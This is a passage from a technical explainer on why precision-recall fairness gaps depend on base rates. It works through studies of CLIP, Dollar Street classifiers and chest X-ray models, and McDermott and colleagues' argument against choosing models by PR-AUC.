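Only the last step applies to COCO, where the gendered words come from captions and have no boxes.

The final protocol keeps these filters and adds sampling. For every label, Hall and colleagues randomly chose the same number of images from each gender, with one positive for every five negatives, so the base rate is always one in six (17%) for both genders. They repeated the draw 250 times, sampling with replacement, and used the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval around each estimate.

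To see the effect of the sampling, suppose CLIP has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.01 for a label in both groups at some threshold, but the label is four times as common among images of women.

| | Images of men | Images of women |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| With the label | 100 | 200 |
| True positives | 60 | 120 |
| False positives | 159 | 78 |
| Precision on all images | 0.27 | 0.61 |
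| Precision with 100 positives and 500 negatives | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Sampling removes the difference in precision, as expected when the error rates are equal. It also raises precision in both groups because it leaves out most of the negatives that could have been false positives.

### What happened to CLIP's gaps

With the fixed ratio, the AP gaps for umbrella, dress and hair, which had favoured images of women, shrank or disappeared. The gaps for earring and helmet reversed. In both Visual Genome and COCO, the baseline had shown no significant difference between the genders when averaged over all labels, but the final protocol showed a significant advantage for images of men.

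The explanation in the table likely applies to the single labels. If annotators mark dresses and hair more often in images of women, the higher base rate raises AP for women, and equalizing the base rates removes that advantage.

The change in the average is harder to interpret because the sampling both gives the genders the same base rate and raises the base rate of rare labels to 17%. The second change can enlarge a gap even where the genders already had equal base rates. For example, a label might have a base rate of 0.5% and a TPR of 0.6 for both genders, but an FPR of 0.05 for men and 0.10 for women. Precision is then 0.06 for men and 0.03 for women, a gap that hardly affects an average over hundreds of labels. At a base rate of 17%, the same error rates give 0.71 and 0.55. Part of the overall advantage for men may therefore come from rare labels whose gaps were previously too small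 to noticeably affect the average. Sampling each label at its own average base rate, instead of using one rate for all labels, would have separated the two effects.

Fixing the ratio had much less effect on gaps in TPR and FPR, which were more sensitive than AP to the group assignment. When Hall and colleagues excluded small boxes, the TPR gap for "base" and the FPR gap for "lace" grew. The FPR gap for "wristlet" was significant under only some filters. Gaps for some animals, such as bears, shrank when they removed the parent-and-child words.

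Thresholds may cause much of this instability. CLIP's similarities have no natural cut-off, so Hall and colleagues set a threshold for each label by maximizing the F1 score on a fifth of the images. Changing the filter changes those images and can move the threshold. F1 also includes precision, so a different base rate can move the threshold too, which changes TPR and FPR. The ROC gap would have avoided both problems because it needs neither a threshold nor a fixed ratio, but Hall and colleagues compare AP only with TPR and FPR.

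### Comparing two models across continents

The other case study uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of people and household objects from around the world. Uploaders supplied the country for each photograph, so Hall and colleagues could group images into Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas without guessing. They compared ViT, a vision transformer, with TResNet, a convolutional network. Both were trained on ImageNet-22K, a large set of labelled photographs.

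Many of the largest gaps initially came from labels with very few images. "Musical instrument" had one image from Africa and seven from Europe, and "dishwasher" had two from Africa and four from Asia. When a group has a single positive image, its average precision (AP) is 1 divided by that image's rank, so moving the image from first place to second cuts the AP from 1 to 0.5. Hall and colleagues therefore removed labels with fewer than 30 images in any group.

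Sampling one positive for every four negatives set the base rate at 20% and shrank the gaps between continents for many labels in both models. It also changed how far apart the two models' gaps were for "shower curtain" and "comb", and which model had the larger gap for "bookcase".

Base rates can affect this comparison even though both models score the same photographs, because the same difference in base rates distorts AP by different amounts depending on how good the model is. Suppose a label has a base rate of 10% on one continent and 2% on another, and neither model's error rates differ between the continents.

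| TPR divided by FPR | Precision at 10% | Precision at 2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (weaker model) | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 100 (stronger model) | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The weaker model looks less fair, although neither model's error rates differ between the two continents. The AP gap would shrink again for even weaker models, to 0.08 for a model that guesses. A developer who picks the model with the smaller AP gap may thus be selecting for higher accuracy, or in some cases lower accuracy, rather than fairness.

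The gaps also depended on how Hall and colleagues matched Dollar Street's labels to labels the models could output. One existing scheme matches "parking lots" to "garage" and "lock on front door" to "lock". Another, made for a smaller set of ImageNet labels, matches them to "parking meter" and "padlock". ViT's gaps for Africa were larger under the second scheme, and changing the sampling ratio cannot correct such poor matches.

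### Whether to equalize base rates

Hall and colleagues want equal base rates because the share of images with each label usually depends on how the dataset was built. They also accept comparing TPR and FPR, which needs no sampling.

The argument is convincing for Visual Genome and COCO, because no user of CLIP will encounter umbrellas and neckties in exactly the proportions found in those datasets. The "doctor" example shows that even the choice of words can change these proportions. Dollar Street is slightly different because dishwashers are more common in some places than others, but the number of dishwasher photographs still depends on which homes the photographers visited. The argument is weaker when the test images reflect how often a disease occurs among the patients a classifier will be used on.

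Each random draw leaves out most of the images. In the made-up example, each draw uses 600 of the 16,000 images of men and 600 of the 8,000 images of women. Half of the women's positives go unused because the men have only 100. Repeating the draw brings in other images but adds computation. The correction formula from Siblini and colleagues would avoid leaving out images, with a reference base rate of 17% for CLIP and 20% for Dollar Street. Researchers would still need repeated sampling to estimate the uncertainty.

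*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) also weights images instead of discarding them, but does so to stop the more common gender from dominating an attribute's overall AP. It tests classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling". If an attribute appears in m images of men and w of women, each positive image of a man gets the weight (m + w)/(2m) and each positive image of a woman gets (m + w)/(2w). With 300 men and 100 women, the weights are 0.67 and 2, so each gender contributes a total weight of 200. This method gives a single AP for men and women together, so it cannot show a gap between them. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) uses the same weighting.

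### Objects that appear together

A fixed ratio controls how often a label appears in each group, but not what else is in the picture. For example, ties may appear with suits more often in images of men than of women. The suit gives the classifier a second clue, so it may rank men's ties higher even if it recognizes the ties equally well in both groups. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can affect every metric. They can affect the ROC gap because the extra clue changes the order of the scores.

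Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) report in *Men Also Do Laundry* that 78.8% of COCO images have more than one labelled object. They also show that balancing labels one at a time can leave combinations of labels unbalanced. In imSitu, a dataset of everyday activities, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but the two together appear more often with women, who tend to be unloading laundry or dishes.

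To isolate the effect, Zhao and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, split the ten digits into two groups, and turned some of the corner pixels white. Each corner was white equally often in both groups, but 80% of the images with both left-hand corners white came from one group. That share rose to 92% in the trained model's predictions. Existing measures of whether a model exaggerates such associations gave a value of 0 because they consider one label at a time. The experiment concerns associations in the training data, but sampling test images one label at a time also misses associations with combinations of labels.

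Controlling for every difference between images of men and women is probably impossible. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that models could still consistently predict gender from images after various combinations of the person, background, objects and colours were hidden. The paper concludes that "it is futile to control for all possible differences" and recommends deciding which differences are acceptable.

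### When a label means different things in each group

Hall and colleagues looked at the images behind the largest gaps that remained after sampling. Many of the labels were unclear, often in ways that differed between groups.

| Label | What the images show |
|---|---|
| Base | Usually a baseball base with men, and the bottom part of an object with women |
| Tie | Sometimes a decorative tie around the waist with women, rarely with men |
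| Necktie | Includes hair ties, much more often with women |
| Dress | Often impossible to tell from a shirt in the images of women |
| Shower | A bucket or basin in about 30% of images from Asia, and under 5% from Europe |
| Toilet paper | Often a source of water, with no paper, in images from Asia |

In a later version of the earlier CLIP paper, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023), Hall, Gustafson and colleagues add that "necktie" sometimes refers to a halter swimsuit, which ties at the neck. They also suggest that hair may be easier to recognize in images of women because it tends to be longer and more prominent.

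Other labels are hard to picture. In an existing survey of how concrete English words are, most of the object labels score above 4.5 out of 5, but "background" scores 3.26 and "measure" 3.59. In Visual Genome's list, "measure" means a step taken towards a goal, but the images with this label often show stairs.

Sampling cannot remove these gaps because it changes the number of positives but not what they show. Suppose CLIP has a ROC-AUC of 0.95 for real neckties in both groups, but 20% of the positives among images of women are hair ties, which it ranks no better than chance. The ROC-AUC for women is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.86. The ROC gap of 0.09 is the same for any ratio of positives to negatives, and the AP gap remains even when both groups have the same ratio.

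Whether such a gap counts against the model depends on the label. A hair tie is not a necktie, so a low score for it is correct and the annotation is wrong. A bucket used for washing is a kind of shower, and a model that recognizes only shower heads works less well for people who use buckets. Both cases can produce an AP gap, so someone has to look at the images to tell them apart. Hall and colleagues recommend defining labels more explicitly, broadening definitions that reflect only the dominant group's version of an object, and giving annotators clearer instructions for images that do not show enough to decide. They also suggest dropping labels that annotators cannot apply reliably. In their view, these gaps can help people investigate a model's errors but are not enough to certify that the model is fair.

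### What later vision studies measure

The later version of the CLIP paper still reports AP gaps without a fixed ratio, although it calls for research into how such choices affect the results. *Attention IoU* (2025) uses a normalized form of AP on CelebA to compare attributes, such as eyeglasses (0.998) and male (0.994), rather than groups of people.

Other studies have followed the advice to use TPR. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), who include several members of Hall's team, compare recall in their benchmark *FACET*, partly to keep a label's prevalence within a group from influencing the result. They addressed the problem of group assignment by hiring trained reviewers to annotate perceived gender, age and skin tone in 32,000 images. *FairDeDup* (2024) uses the same recall gaps on the same images. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a benchmark for face detection, computes recall for each group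 and takes the standard deviation across groups. Recall is convenient in detection because a false positive may not show a person, in which case it has no group.

FACET tests the version of CLIP that Hall and colleagues tested. For each image of one person, CLIP chooses one of 52 descriptions, such as "nurse" or "gardener". Recall for "nurse" is the share of nurses for whom CLIP chooses "nurse". It was 12.9 percentage points higher for women than for men, while recall for "gardener" was 16.4 points higher for men.

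Recall alone can still mislead. For "retailer", recall was 17.0 points higher for women, but the true negative rate also differed by 3.8 points, the largest gender difference in that rate. Gustafson and colleagues infer that CLIP labels women as retailers too often. Some of the higher recall may therefore come from a tendency to apply the label to women whether or not they are retailers. A ROC gap computed from CLIP's scores for "retailer" would help to test this, because raising all women's scores by the same amount would not change it.

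## A 2025 chest X-ray study that set out to reduce precision-recall gaps

In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) compared the PR-AUC of chest X-ray classifiers between groups at the base rates in the data, contrary to what Hall and colleagues recommend. They defined bias as the resulting gap and tuned models to reduce it. Their starting model had an average PR-AUC gap of 1.6 percentage points between the sexes, 4.1 between age groups and 8.7 between races. Base rates in their data differ enough between races that a classifier with the same error rates for everyone would still have a gap nearly as large as the 8.7-point one.

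### Data, model and tuning score

The images come from two public collections, CheXpert from Stanford Health Care and MIMIC from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Excluding side views, CheXpert contains 112,105 X-rays and MIMIC contains 139,508. Mottez and colleagues compared men with women, patients under 70 with those 70 or older, and White, Black and Asian patients with each other. In CheXpert, 78.2% of the images are of White patients, 14.7% of Asian patients and 7.1% of Black patients.

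The study covered four findings: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lung tissue), pleural effusion, and lung opacity (an area that looks whiter than healthy lung). A finding qualified only if it had a ROC-AUC above 0.70 and a base rate of at least 10%. *Lightweight Model Adaptation for Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning Models*, Mottez's course report on an earlier stage of the work, instead required a PR-AUC above 0.50, which rare findings are less likely to reach. The three-level classifier from the worked example has a ROC-AUC of 0.825, but its AP would be only 0.36 at cardiomegaly's overall base rate of 12.2%.

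The method keeps most of the original model unchanged but replaces its last layer, or head. DenseNet-121, a neural network already trained on CheXpert, converts each image into 1,024 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard compression step, shortens this list while keeping 95% of the variance. In place of the head, XGBoost then predicts the four findings by building decision trees one after another, so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Retraining the head means fitting about 20,000 parameters, compared with about 8 million for the whole network.

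To choose settings such as the number of trees, Mottez and colleagues scored each candidate on validation images:

score = PR-AUC − (sex gap + age gap + race gap).

All three gaps are PR gaps, and the one for race is the largest difference between any two racial groups. Raising overall PR-AUC by one point therefore counts as much as reducing any one gap by one point.

### What the new head and active learning did

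On CheXpert, the XGBoost head raised overall PR-AUC and reduced the gaps for sex, age and race. Mottez and colleagues plot these changes instead of tabulating them. They found the same pattern with a second network, ResNet-50. Of the other heads they tried, logistic regression reduced the sex and age gaps but had less effect on the race gap. A single decision tree and an ordinary random forest performed close to chance.

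The researchers also compared the new head with methods that retrain the whole network, such as giving some groups more weight or penalizing the network for encoding sex, age and race. The new head did as well or better. Combining it with active learning, in which the model helps select its training images, gave the smallest gaps for sex, age and race on both CheXpert and MIMIC. Training began with 15,000 labelled images, and in each of ten rounds the researchers added 2,000 about which the model was uncertain, for a total of 35,000.

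MIMIC is the harder test because it comes from another hospital. In the course report, where Mottez trained models only on CheXpert, the new head alone reduced every gap on both datasets except the race gap on MIMIC. Mottez also tried two larger medical image models in that report and found no clear pattern. With one of them, MedImageInsight, the new head increased the race and sex gaps on CheXpert. Mottez and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but in the later paper they tested it on two networks of the same general type.

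### How large a gap the base rates could produce

Mottez and colleagues tabulate the base rates in CheXpert and warn that the differences "could introduce confounding if not accounted for". The PR gap does not account for them. A calculation that is not in their paper illustrates the effect. Every racial group has the TPRs and FPRs of the three-level example, and only the base rate differs.

| Finding | White | Asian | Black | PR gap from base rates alone |
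|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 11.5% | 12.9% | 18.3% | 12.1 points |
| Pleural effusion | 40.0% | 41.5% | 33.3% | 7.0 points |
| Edema | 24.0% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 6.5 points |
| Lung opacity | 49.7% | 49.0% | 47.9% | 1.2 points |

The mean precision-recall gap is 6.7 points, although the classifier ranks images equally well in every group, so its ROC gap is 0. The reported race gap is 8.7 points.

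The calculation shows that base rates can produce gaps as large as the reported ones, but not that they explain 6.7 of the 8.7 points. The same calculation gives 1.0 point for sex, where the study reports 1.6, and 6.8 points for age, where it reports only 4.1. The real model evidently has a different ROC curve from the three-level classifier, and its curves may differ between groups. If it ranks older patients' images less well, for example, their higher base rates would hide part of the problem and make the age gap look smaller.

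The race gap also combines differences that point in opposite directions. In the calculation, Black patients have the highest AP for cardiomegaly and edema and the lowest for effusion and lung opacity. Because the four gaps are unsigned, their average does not identify a disadvantaged group. Chance also inflates the race gap, since it is based on the largest of three differences and one group is small.

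### Base rates in the test images

The base rates in the table describe the CheXpert data as a whole, but the gaps depend on the base rates in the test images, which Mottez and colleagues do not give. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) report test-set base rates for a different split of the same two collections in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. In their CheXpert test images, 41% of White, 44% of Asian and 33% of Black patients' scans show pleural effusion. With these rates, the illustrative gap for effusion is about 9 points instead of 7.

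Their MIMIC test images have effusion rates of 27%, 28% and 17%. Equal error rates would then give a gap of about 14.5 points, roughly twice the CheXpert figure. This may be one reason the race gap on MIMIC was the exception in the course report, although the average there also includes three other findings.

Base rates also complicate comparisons of overall PR-AUC between hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an effusion prevalence of 38.6% in CheXpert and 20.0% in MIMIC. The three-level classifier would have an AP of 0.69 at CheXpert's rate and 0.49 at MIMIC's. A reader might conclude from this drop that the model had failed to transfer to the new hospital, even though it ranks images equally well in both.

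### Evidence of a real difference in ranking

There is some evidence that models detect effusion less well in Black patients for reasons other than base rates. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test images so that the racial groups had equal size, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. The preprint of their study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), reports that on CheXpert the ROC-AUC for effusion was lower for Black patients both before and after resampling. Their models differed from those Mottez and colleagues used, but had the same architecture and were trained on the same collection. The PR gap for effusion may well partly reflect a similar difference in performance.

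For the label "no finding", by contrast, resampling seemed to remove the racial differences in TPR and FPR on CheXpert. A difference in base rate alone does not change a group's FPR at a fixed threshold, so the more likely causes of these differences are age and the mix of diseases. Black patients in CheXpert are five to eight years younger on average than patients in the other two groups.

Mottez and colleagues give error rates for one example, effusion in women of different races. Before mitigation, the model missed 15.9% of effusions in White women, 15.4% in Black women and 13.6% in Asian women. The FPRs differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The differences are small, and Black women did not have the highest share of missed cases, although their group's lower base rate would tend to give it the lowest PR-AUC. Figures for women at one threshold don't show the shape of the whole curves,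 but they are a reason not to read the PR gap as a measure of missed disease.

After mitigation the three rates were 14.9%, 14.3% and 13.9%. The largest difference fell from 2.3 points to 1.0, partly because the rate for Asian women rose slightly. (Mottez and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep recall above 0.95, yet these rates imply a recall of about 0.85. Perhaps the thresholds came from other images.)

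Mottez and colleagues also checked whether unreliable labels could explain the gaps. Eight radiologists read a separate set of images, and on average 9.6% of the radiologists disagreed with the majority for White patients and 8.7% for Asian patients. They infer that label noise is probably not a major cause. However, their breakdown by race has no Black patients, so it cannot support that conclusion for the group with the most unusual base rates. Agreement also does not rule out errors that all the radiologists share. In a preprint, Glocker and colleagues identify systematic misdiagnosis of some groups as a possible source of label noise, and note that resampling cannot correct it.

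### What tuning on the PR gap can reward

Mottez and colleagues justify their definition of bias by arguing that there is no evidence that X-rays from some groups are harder to classify, so a model should do equally well on all groups. If they are right about the X-rays, their argument supports a target of equal ROC areas. A model that ranked every group's images equally well would meet that target, but the PR gap would penalize it because its PR areas would be unequal at these base rates. In the illustrative calculation, that model loses 14.5 points of the tuning score to the three gaps.

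A model can reduce this penalty in two ways that have little to do with fairness. The first is to become more accurate for everyone, as in the earlier comparison of a weaker and a stronger model. If the three-level classifier's FPRs at the top and middle thresholds fell by half in every group, the mean race gap due to base rates would drop from 6.7 to 5.8 points. The XGBoost head raised overall PR-AUC as well as reducing the gaps, so some of the reduction may have come from higher accuracy overall.

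The second way is harmful. For cardiomegaly, the three-level classifier has an AP of 0.46 for Black patients and 0.34 for White patients because the base rates differ. Suppose the classifier gets worse for Black patients only and gives the top score to 23% of their healthy images instead of 10%, with the extra images coming from the middle level. Their AP falls to 0.34, the same as for White patients.

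| Cardiomegaly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AP, Black patients | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AP, White patients | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| PR gap between the three races | 12.1 points | 2.8 points |
| ROC-AUC, Black patients | 0.825 | 0.77 |
| ROC-AUC, White and Asian patients | 0.825 | 0.825 |

Because only 7% of the images are from Black patients, overall AP falls by 1.2 points. If the sex and age gaps stay the same, the tuning score for this finding rises by about 8 points. Choosing by this score would mean rejecting a classifier with equal error rates in favor of one that gives healthy Black patients more than twice as many false alarms at the top threshold.

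Nothing in the study shows that this happened, and the small differences in the effusion example suggest that it did not happen there. Publishing each group's ROC-AUC before and after tuning would show whether it did. Mottez and colleagues acknowledge that reducing bias may put some groups at a disadvantage. The other term in the score, overall PR-AUC, can also favour groups with higher base rates, as the next section explains.

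The developers could make the tuning safer by replacing the PR gaps with ROC gaps, or by computing every group's precision at one reference base rate, as Siblini and colleagues do. With either change, the tuning would not penalize a classifier whose error rates are equal across groups at every threshold.

### Should a fairness measure include real base rates?

The best argument for keeping base rates in the measure is that they affect precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value, and precision directly affects patients. At the three-level classifier's top threshold, positive results for cardiomegaly would be correct 57% of the time for Black patients and 44% of the time for White patients. A White patient called back for a heart scan would be more likely to have had unnecessary worry and an unnecessary test.

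The difference can be larger when a clinic wants to miss very few cases. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to evaluation, gives an example with a threshold that finds 95% of the positives. At 10% prevalence, the precision is 0.353, so nearly two in three positive results are wrong. The same error rates in a group with 5% prevalence would give a precision of 0.21, so about four in five positive results would be wrong. If positive results led to biopsies, a larger share of the people biopsied in the second group would be healthy, even with equal ROC curves.

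A related argument is that precision measures whether people can rely on a prediction. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes precision averaged over classes as a measure of "prediction trustworthiness". It also proposes recalculating this average as if all classes were equally common, but the result is no longer the chance that a prediction is right for the people actually tested.

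Sutariya and Petersen agree with Hall and colleagues that PR areas should not be compared between groups with different base rates. Accuracy has a similar problem. When they tested a skin cancer model, they found significant differences between patient groups in accuracy, apparently because of base rates, but not in ROC-AUC.

Precision depends on both the model and the population. Lower precision for White patients with suspected cardiomegaly is worth knowing about before anyone uses the model, but it does not by itself show that the model recognizes the disease less well in them. It is also debatable which group is better off, since Black patients get more reliable positive results in this example only because more of them are ill.

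What to do about a precision-recall gap depends on its cause. If a model ranks one group's images badly, better training data or a better model may help. If it ranks both groups' images equally well but the disease is rarer in one group, retraining can equalize precision only by making predictions nearly perfect for everyone or worse for one group. A clinic could instead confirm positive results with a second test before treatment, or tell patients how often a positive result is wrong.

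The PR gap is an awkward measure even for someone who cares mainly about precision. AP averages precision over every level of recall, including levels at which no clinic would operate, whereas a patient receives a result at one threshold. Precision at that threshold directly measures how likely a positive result is to be correct. It should be measured on images with the same base rates as the clinic's own patients, since the large differences between CheXpert and MIMIC show that one hospital's rates may be a poor guide to another's.

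## Choosing a model by its overall precision-recall area

Mottez and colleagues' tuning score includes PR-AUC computed over all patients. Many developers use only this overall PR-AUC and keep the version of a classifier with the highest value. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), for example, picks its final classifier by PR-AUC on validation images because many abnormalities are rare. When base rates differ between groups, selecting by overall PR-AUC tends to favour models that improve performance on the group with the higher base rate.

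McDermott, Zhang and colleagues make this case in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They also dispute the usual reason for the practice, that PR-AUC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. With the help of language models, they searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it.

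### How each area weighs false positives

Both areas are averages over the positive images. Take one positive with score t, and assume no ties. The negatives that outrank it are a share FPR(t) of all negatives, so it beats the remaining 1 − FPR(t). Averaging over the positives gives the ROC-AUC:

ROC-AUC = 1 − mean of FPR(t).

AP is the average of the precision at each positive's score. Precision is 1 minus the share of false positives among the images called positive. Let b be the base rate of the whole test set and q(t) the share of all images that score t or higher. False positives are (1 − b) FPR(t) of all images, and therefore (1 − b) FPR(t) / q(t) of those called positive, so

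PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − b) × mean of [FPR(t) / q(t)].

This is Theorem 1 of McDermott and colleagues. For the four images from scikit-learn's documentation, FPR is 0 at the first positive and 0.5 at the second, where q is 0.75. The formulas give an ROC area of 0.75 and a precision-recall area of 0.83, the same values as before.

The factor 1 − b is the same for every model tested on the same images, so it cannot affect which model has the highest PR-AUC, but the division by q(t) can. PR-AUC multiplies the FPR at threshold t by 100 if 1% of the images score t or higher, but by only 2 if half of them do.

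### Which corrections count most

The smallest possible improvement to a ranking is to swap a negative with the positive directly below it. This puts one more positive-negative pair in the right order, so ROC-AUC rises by 1 divided by the total number of positive-negative pairs, wherever in the ranking the swap happens.

For AP the position matters. Suppose the negative is at rank k and the positive at rank k + 1, with m positives among the first k + 1 images. The swap raises the precision at that positive from m/(k + 1) to m/k and changes nothing else. If the test set has P positives, AP rises by

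m / (k (k + 1) P).

For example, a classifier might rank twelve chest X-rays for effusion. The first six are from older patients and are, in order, positive, negative, positive, positive, negative, negative. The last six are from younger patients, and only the third, at rank 9, is positive. The base rate is 50% for older patients and 17% for younger patients. A developer has two candidate models, each correcting one mistake.

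| | Original | Swaps ranks 2 and 3 | Swaps ranks 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ROC-AUC | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Overall PR-AUC | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| ROC-AUC, older patients | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| ROC-AUC, younger patients | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| ROC gap | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Overall ROC-AUC is the same for both candidates, but the first raises PR-AUC six times as much as the second. A developer who chooses by PR-AUC will therefore select the first model, which widens the ROC gap and leaves performance for younger patients unchanged.

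Theorem 2 is slightly too strong in stating that a swap at a higher score always adds more to PR-AUC than one at a lower score. The gain depends on the precision at that point in the list as well as on the rank, and precision sometimes rises further down. Suppose a list starts with four negatives, followed by two positives, a negative and a positive. Swapping ranks 4 and 5 adds 0.0167 to AP, while swapping ranks 7 and 8 adds 0.0179. But a classifier that gives its four highest scores to negatives is poor, and the theorem is a good guide for better rankings.

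### Why the group with the higher base rate gains

The younger patients are disadvantaged in the example because their images have lower scores. Calibration tends to produce this pattern. If a classifier is calibrated for a group, the group's average score equals its base rate b, so at most a fraction b/τ of its images can score above τ. With a base rate of 1%, no more than 2% of the images can score above 0.5.

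Theorem 3 takes this to the limit. It assumes two groups and a classifier that is perfectly calibrated for one of them. As that group's base rate tends to 0 and the other group stays the same, the most valuable swap for overall PR-AUC will almost certainly be between two images from the other group. (More precisely, the probability of this tends to 1.)

The limit is weaker evidence against PR-AUC than it appears. In a test set of fixed size, a group whose base rate tends to 0 eventually has no positives, so it has no misordered pairs within the group. Its negatives also score too low to outrank the other group's positives. Any remaining mistake is therefore in the other group, and a developer choosing by ROC-AUC would have to correct the same mistake. The case against PR-AUC depends instead on Theorem 2 and the experiments, which provide the evidence at ordinary base rates.

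Calibration is also a demanding assumption, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge. The three-level classifier from the worked example cannot be calibrated for both groups, and B, despite its lower base rate, accounts for 75 of the 110 images at the top level. If a new version moved ten positives from the middle level to the top, overall PR-AUC would rise by the same amount whether they came from A or B. PR-AUC gives more weight to improvements among high-scoring images, and a group benefits from this only if many of its images score highly.

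McDermott and colleagues name two further limits of the theory. It does not account for a task being harder in one group than in another, and it compares only two groups at a time.

### A simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%

To see what happens away from the limit, McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size with base rates of 5% and 1%. They drew scores with a ROC-AUC of about 0.85 and improved the ranking step by step, choosing each change by either overall ROC-AUC or overall PR-AUC. They repeated this on 20 random datasets.

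One procedure corrected a single misordered pair at each of 50 steps. The group with the 5% base rate improved much more than the other group under PR-AUC, while the two improved about equally under ROC-AUC. The procedure's design nearly guarantees this result, because each step corrected the highest-scoring mistake for PR-AUC and a random one for ROC-AUC.

McDermott and colleagues also used a procedure closer to real model development, where a new version can be better in some respects and worse in others. At each of 25 steps, they generated several random reorderings that moved images by up to three positions, and kept the one with the best overall score. Choosing by ROC-AUC raised the ROC-AUC of both groups, while choosing by PR-AUC raised the ROC-AUC of the 5% group and lowered that of the 1% group.

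This result is the more convincing of the two because PR-AUC is the only part of the procedure that singles out the top of the list. However, the test was very small. Each group had 100 images, so a base rate of 1% means one positive, and the group's ROC-AUC depends entirely on where that image ranks. The direction of the effect is probably reliable after 20 repetitions, but its size is not a reliable estimate for a hospital's test set.

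### Tests on four datasets, none of them images

McDermott and colleagues then compared groups by sex and by race in each of four real tabular datasets. MIMIC here means hospital measurements such as laboratory values, not the X-ray collection. The table gives the higher and lower base rate in each comparison, with their ratio in brackets.

| What the model predicts | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 30.1%, 10.7% (2.81) | 24.6%, 12.2% (2.02) |
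| Death in intensive care (MIMIC) | 12.5%, 11.9% (1.05) | 13.9%, 9.3% (1.49) |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | 52.0%, 39.4% (1.32) | 55.4%, 42.3% (1.31) |
| Passing the bar exam (LSAC) | 96.0%, 95.0% (1.01) | 96.5%, 77.2% (1.25) |

They trained many XGBoost models on each dataset, weighting the higher-base-rate group from 1 to 50 times as heavily as the other group so that the models favoured different groups. For each model, they computed overall ROC-AUC and PR-AUC on validation data and the signed ROC gap on test data, which is positive when the higher-base-rate group did better. If PR-AUC favours that group, the gap should tend to increase with PR-AUC, and more strongly than with ROC-AUC.

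Results were mixed when the groups' base rates were similar. When the base rates were further apart, PR-AUC was associated with a more positive gap than ROC-AUC was. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the disparity in base rates and the strength of this effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002). McDermott and colleagues report similar results for neural networks.

The correlation is high, but it comes from eight points in four datasets, and two points from the same dataset are not independent. Only two ratios are 2 or more, and both are from Adult. It is also unclear how the disparity is measured, because it is the prevalence gap in the text but the prevalence ratio in a caption. The two measures rank the comparisons differently. For example, race in LSAC has the second-largest difference but the third-smallest ratio. The effect is a difference between two correlations, so it shows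 a tendency but not how many points choosing a model by PR-AUC would add to the ROC gap.

This evidence is indirect for image classifiers. Among the four CheXpert findings that Mottez and colleagues studied, the largest ratio between racial groups is 1.6, for cardiomegaly, and the others are 1.25 or less. The effect on the tabular data was weak or inconsistent at similar ratios, so the overall PR-AUC in their tuning score is probably a smaller problem than the PR gaps they subtracted from it.

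Overall ROC-AUC is not neutral between groups either, because every corrected pair counts equally and some groups have far more pairs than others. With the simulation's base rates, 41% of all positive-negative pairs lie within the group with the 5% base rate and under 9% within the group with the 1% base rate. The rest combine an image from each group. Group size matters even more. McDermott and colleagues made the groups equal in size, whereas Black patients account for 7.1% of the CheXpert images. If base rates were equal, only 0.5% of the pairs would consist of two Black patients' images. A fall in ROC-AUC from 0.825 to 0.77 within this group would, through those pairs, lower the overall area by less than 0.0003, so a developer would have to check the group's own area to notice it.

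### Is ROC-AUC misleading when positives are rare?

The belief that McDermott and colleagues criticized is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases such as card fraud, warns that ROC-AUC "may be dominated by the abundant normal samples" and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier in favour of PR-AUC. This warning is hard to reconcile with Theorem 1, because ROC-AUC gives every positive the same weight. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the ROC curve on the grounds that the curve does not depend on the base rate.

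A better version of the complaint is that ROC-AUC does not reflect the absolute number of errors, as *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes. Suppose a test set has 100 positives and 100,000 negatives, and 1,000 negatives outrank every positive. The ROC-AUC is 0.99, yet a doctor working down the list would go through 1,000 false alarms before reaching the first real case. The PR-AUC is 0.05, which gives a much better idea of what using the list would be like.

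McDermott and colleagues accept that ROC-AUC can give too flattering an impression of a model, but they consider this irrelevant to choosing between models, which depends only on which one scores higher. Raising ROC-AUC to a power greater than one would lower the values without changing the order of the models. Their argument seems right, and it means that PR-AUC's lower values are a reason to report it but not to choose models by it.

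Direct objections to their argument seem to be rare. A post on the research blog Blopig accepts that PR-AUC is a biased optimization target that can favour groups with higher base rates, but defends it as an evaluation measure. This distinction no longer holds when someone uses the evaluation to choose a model.

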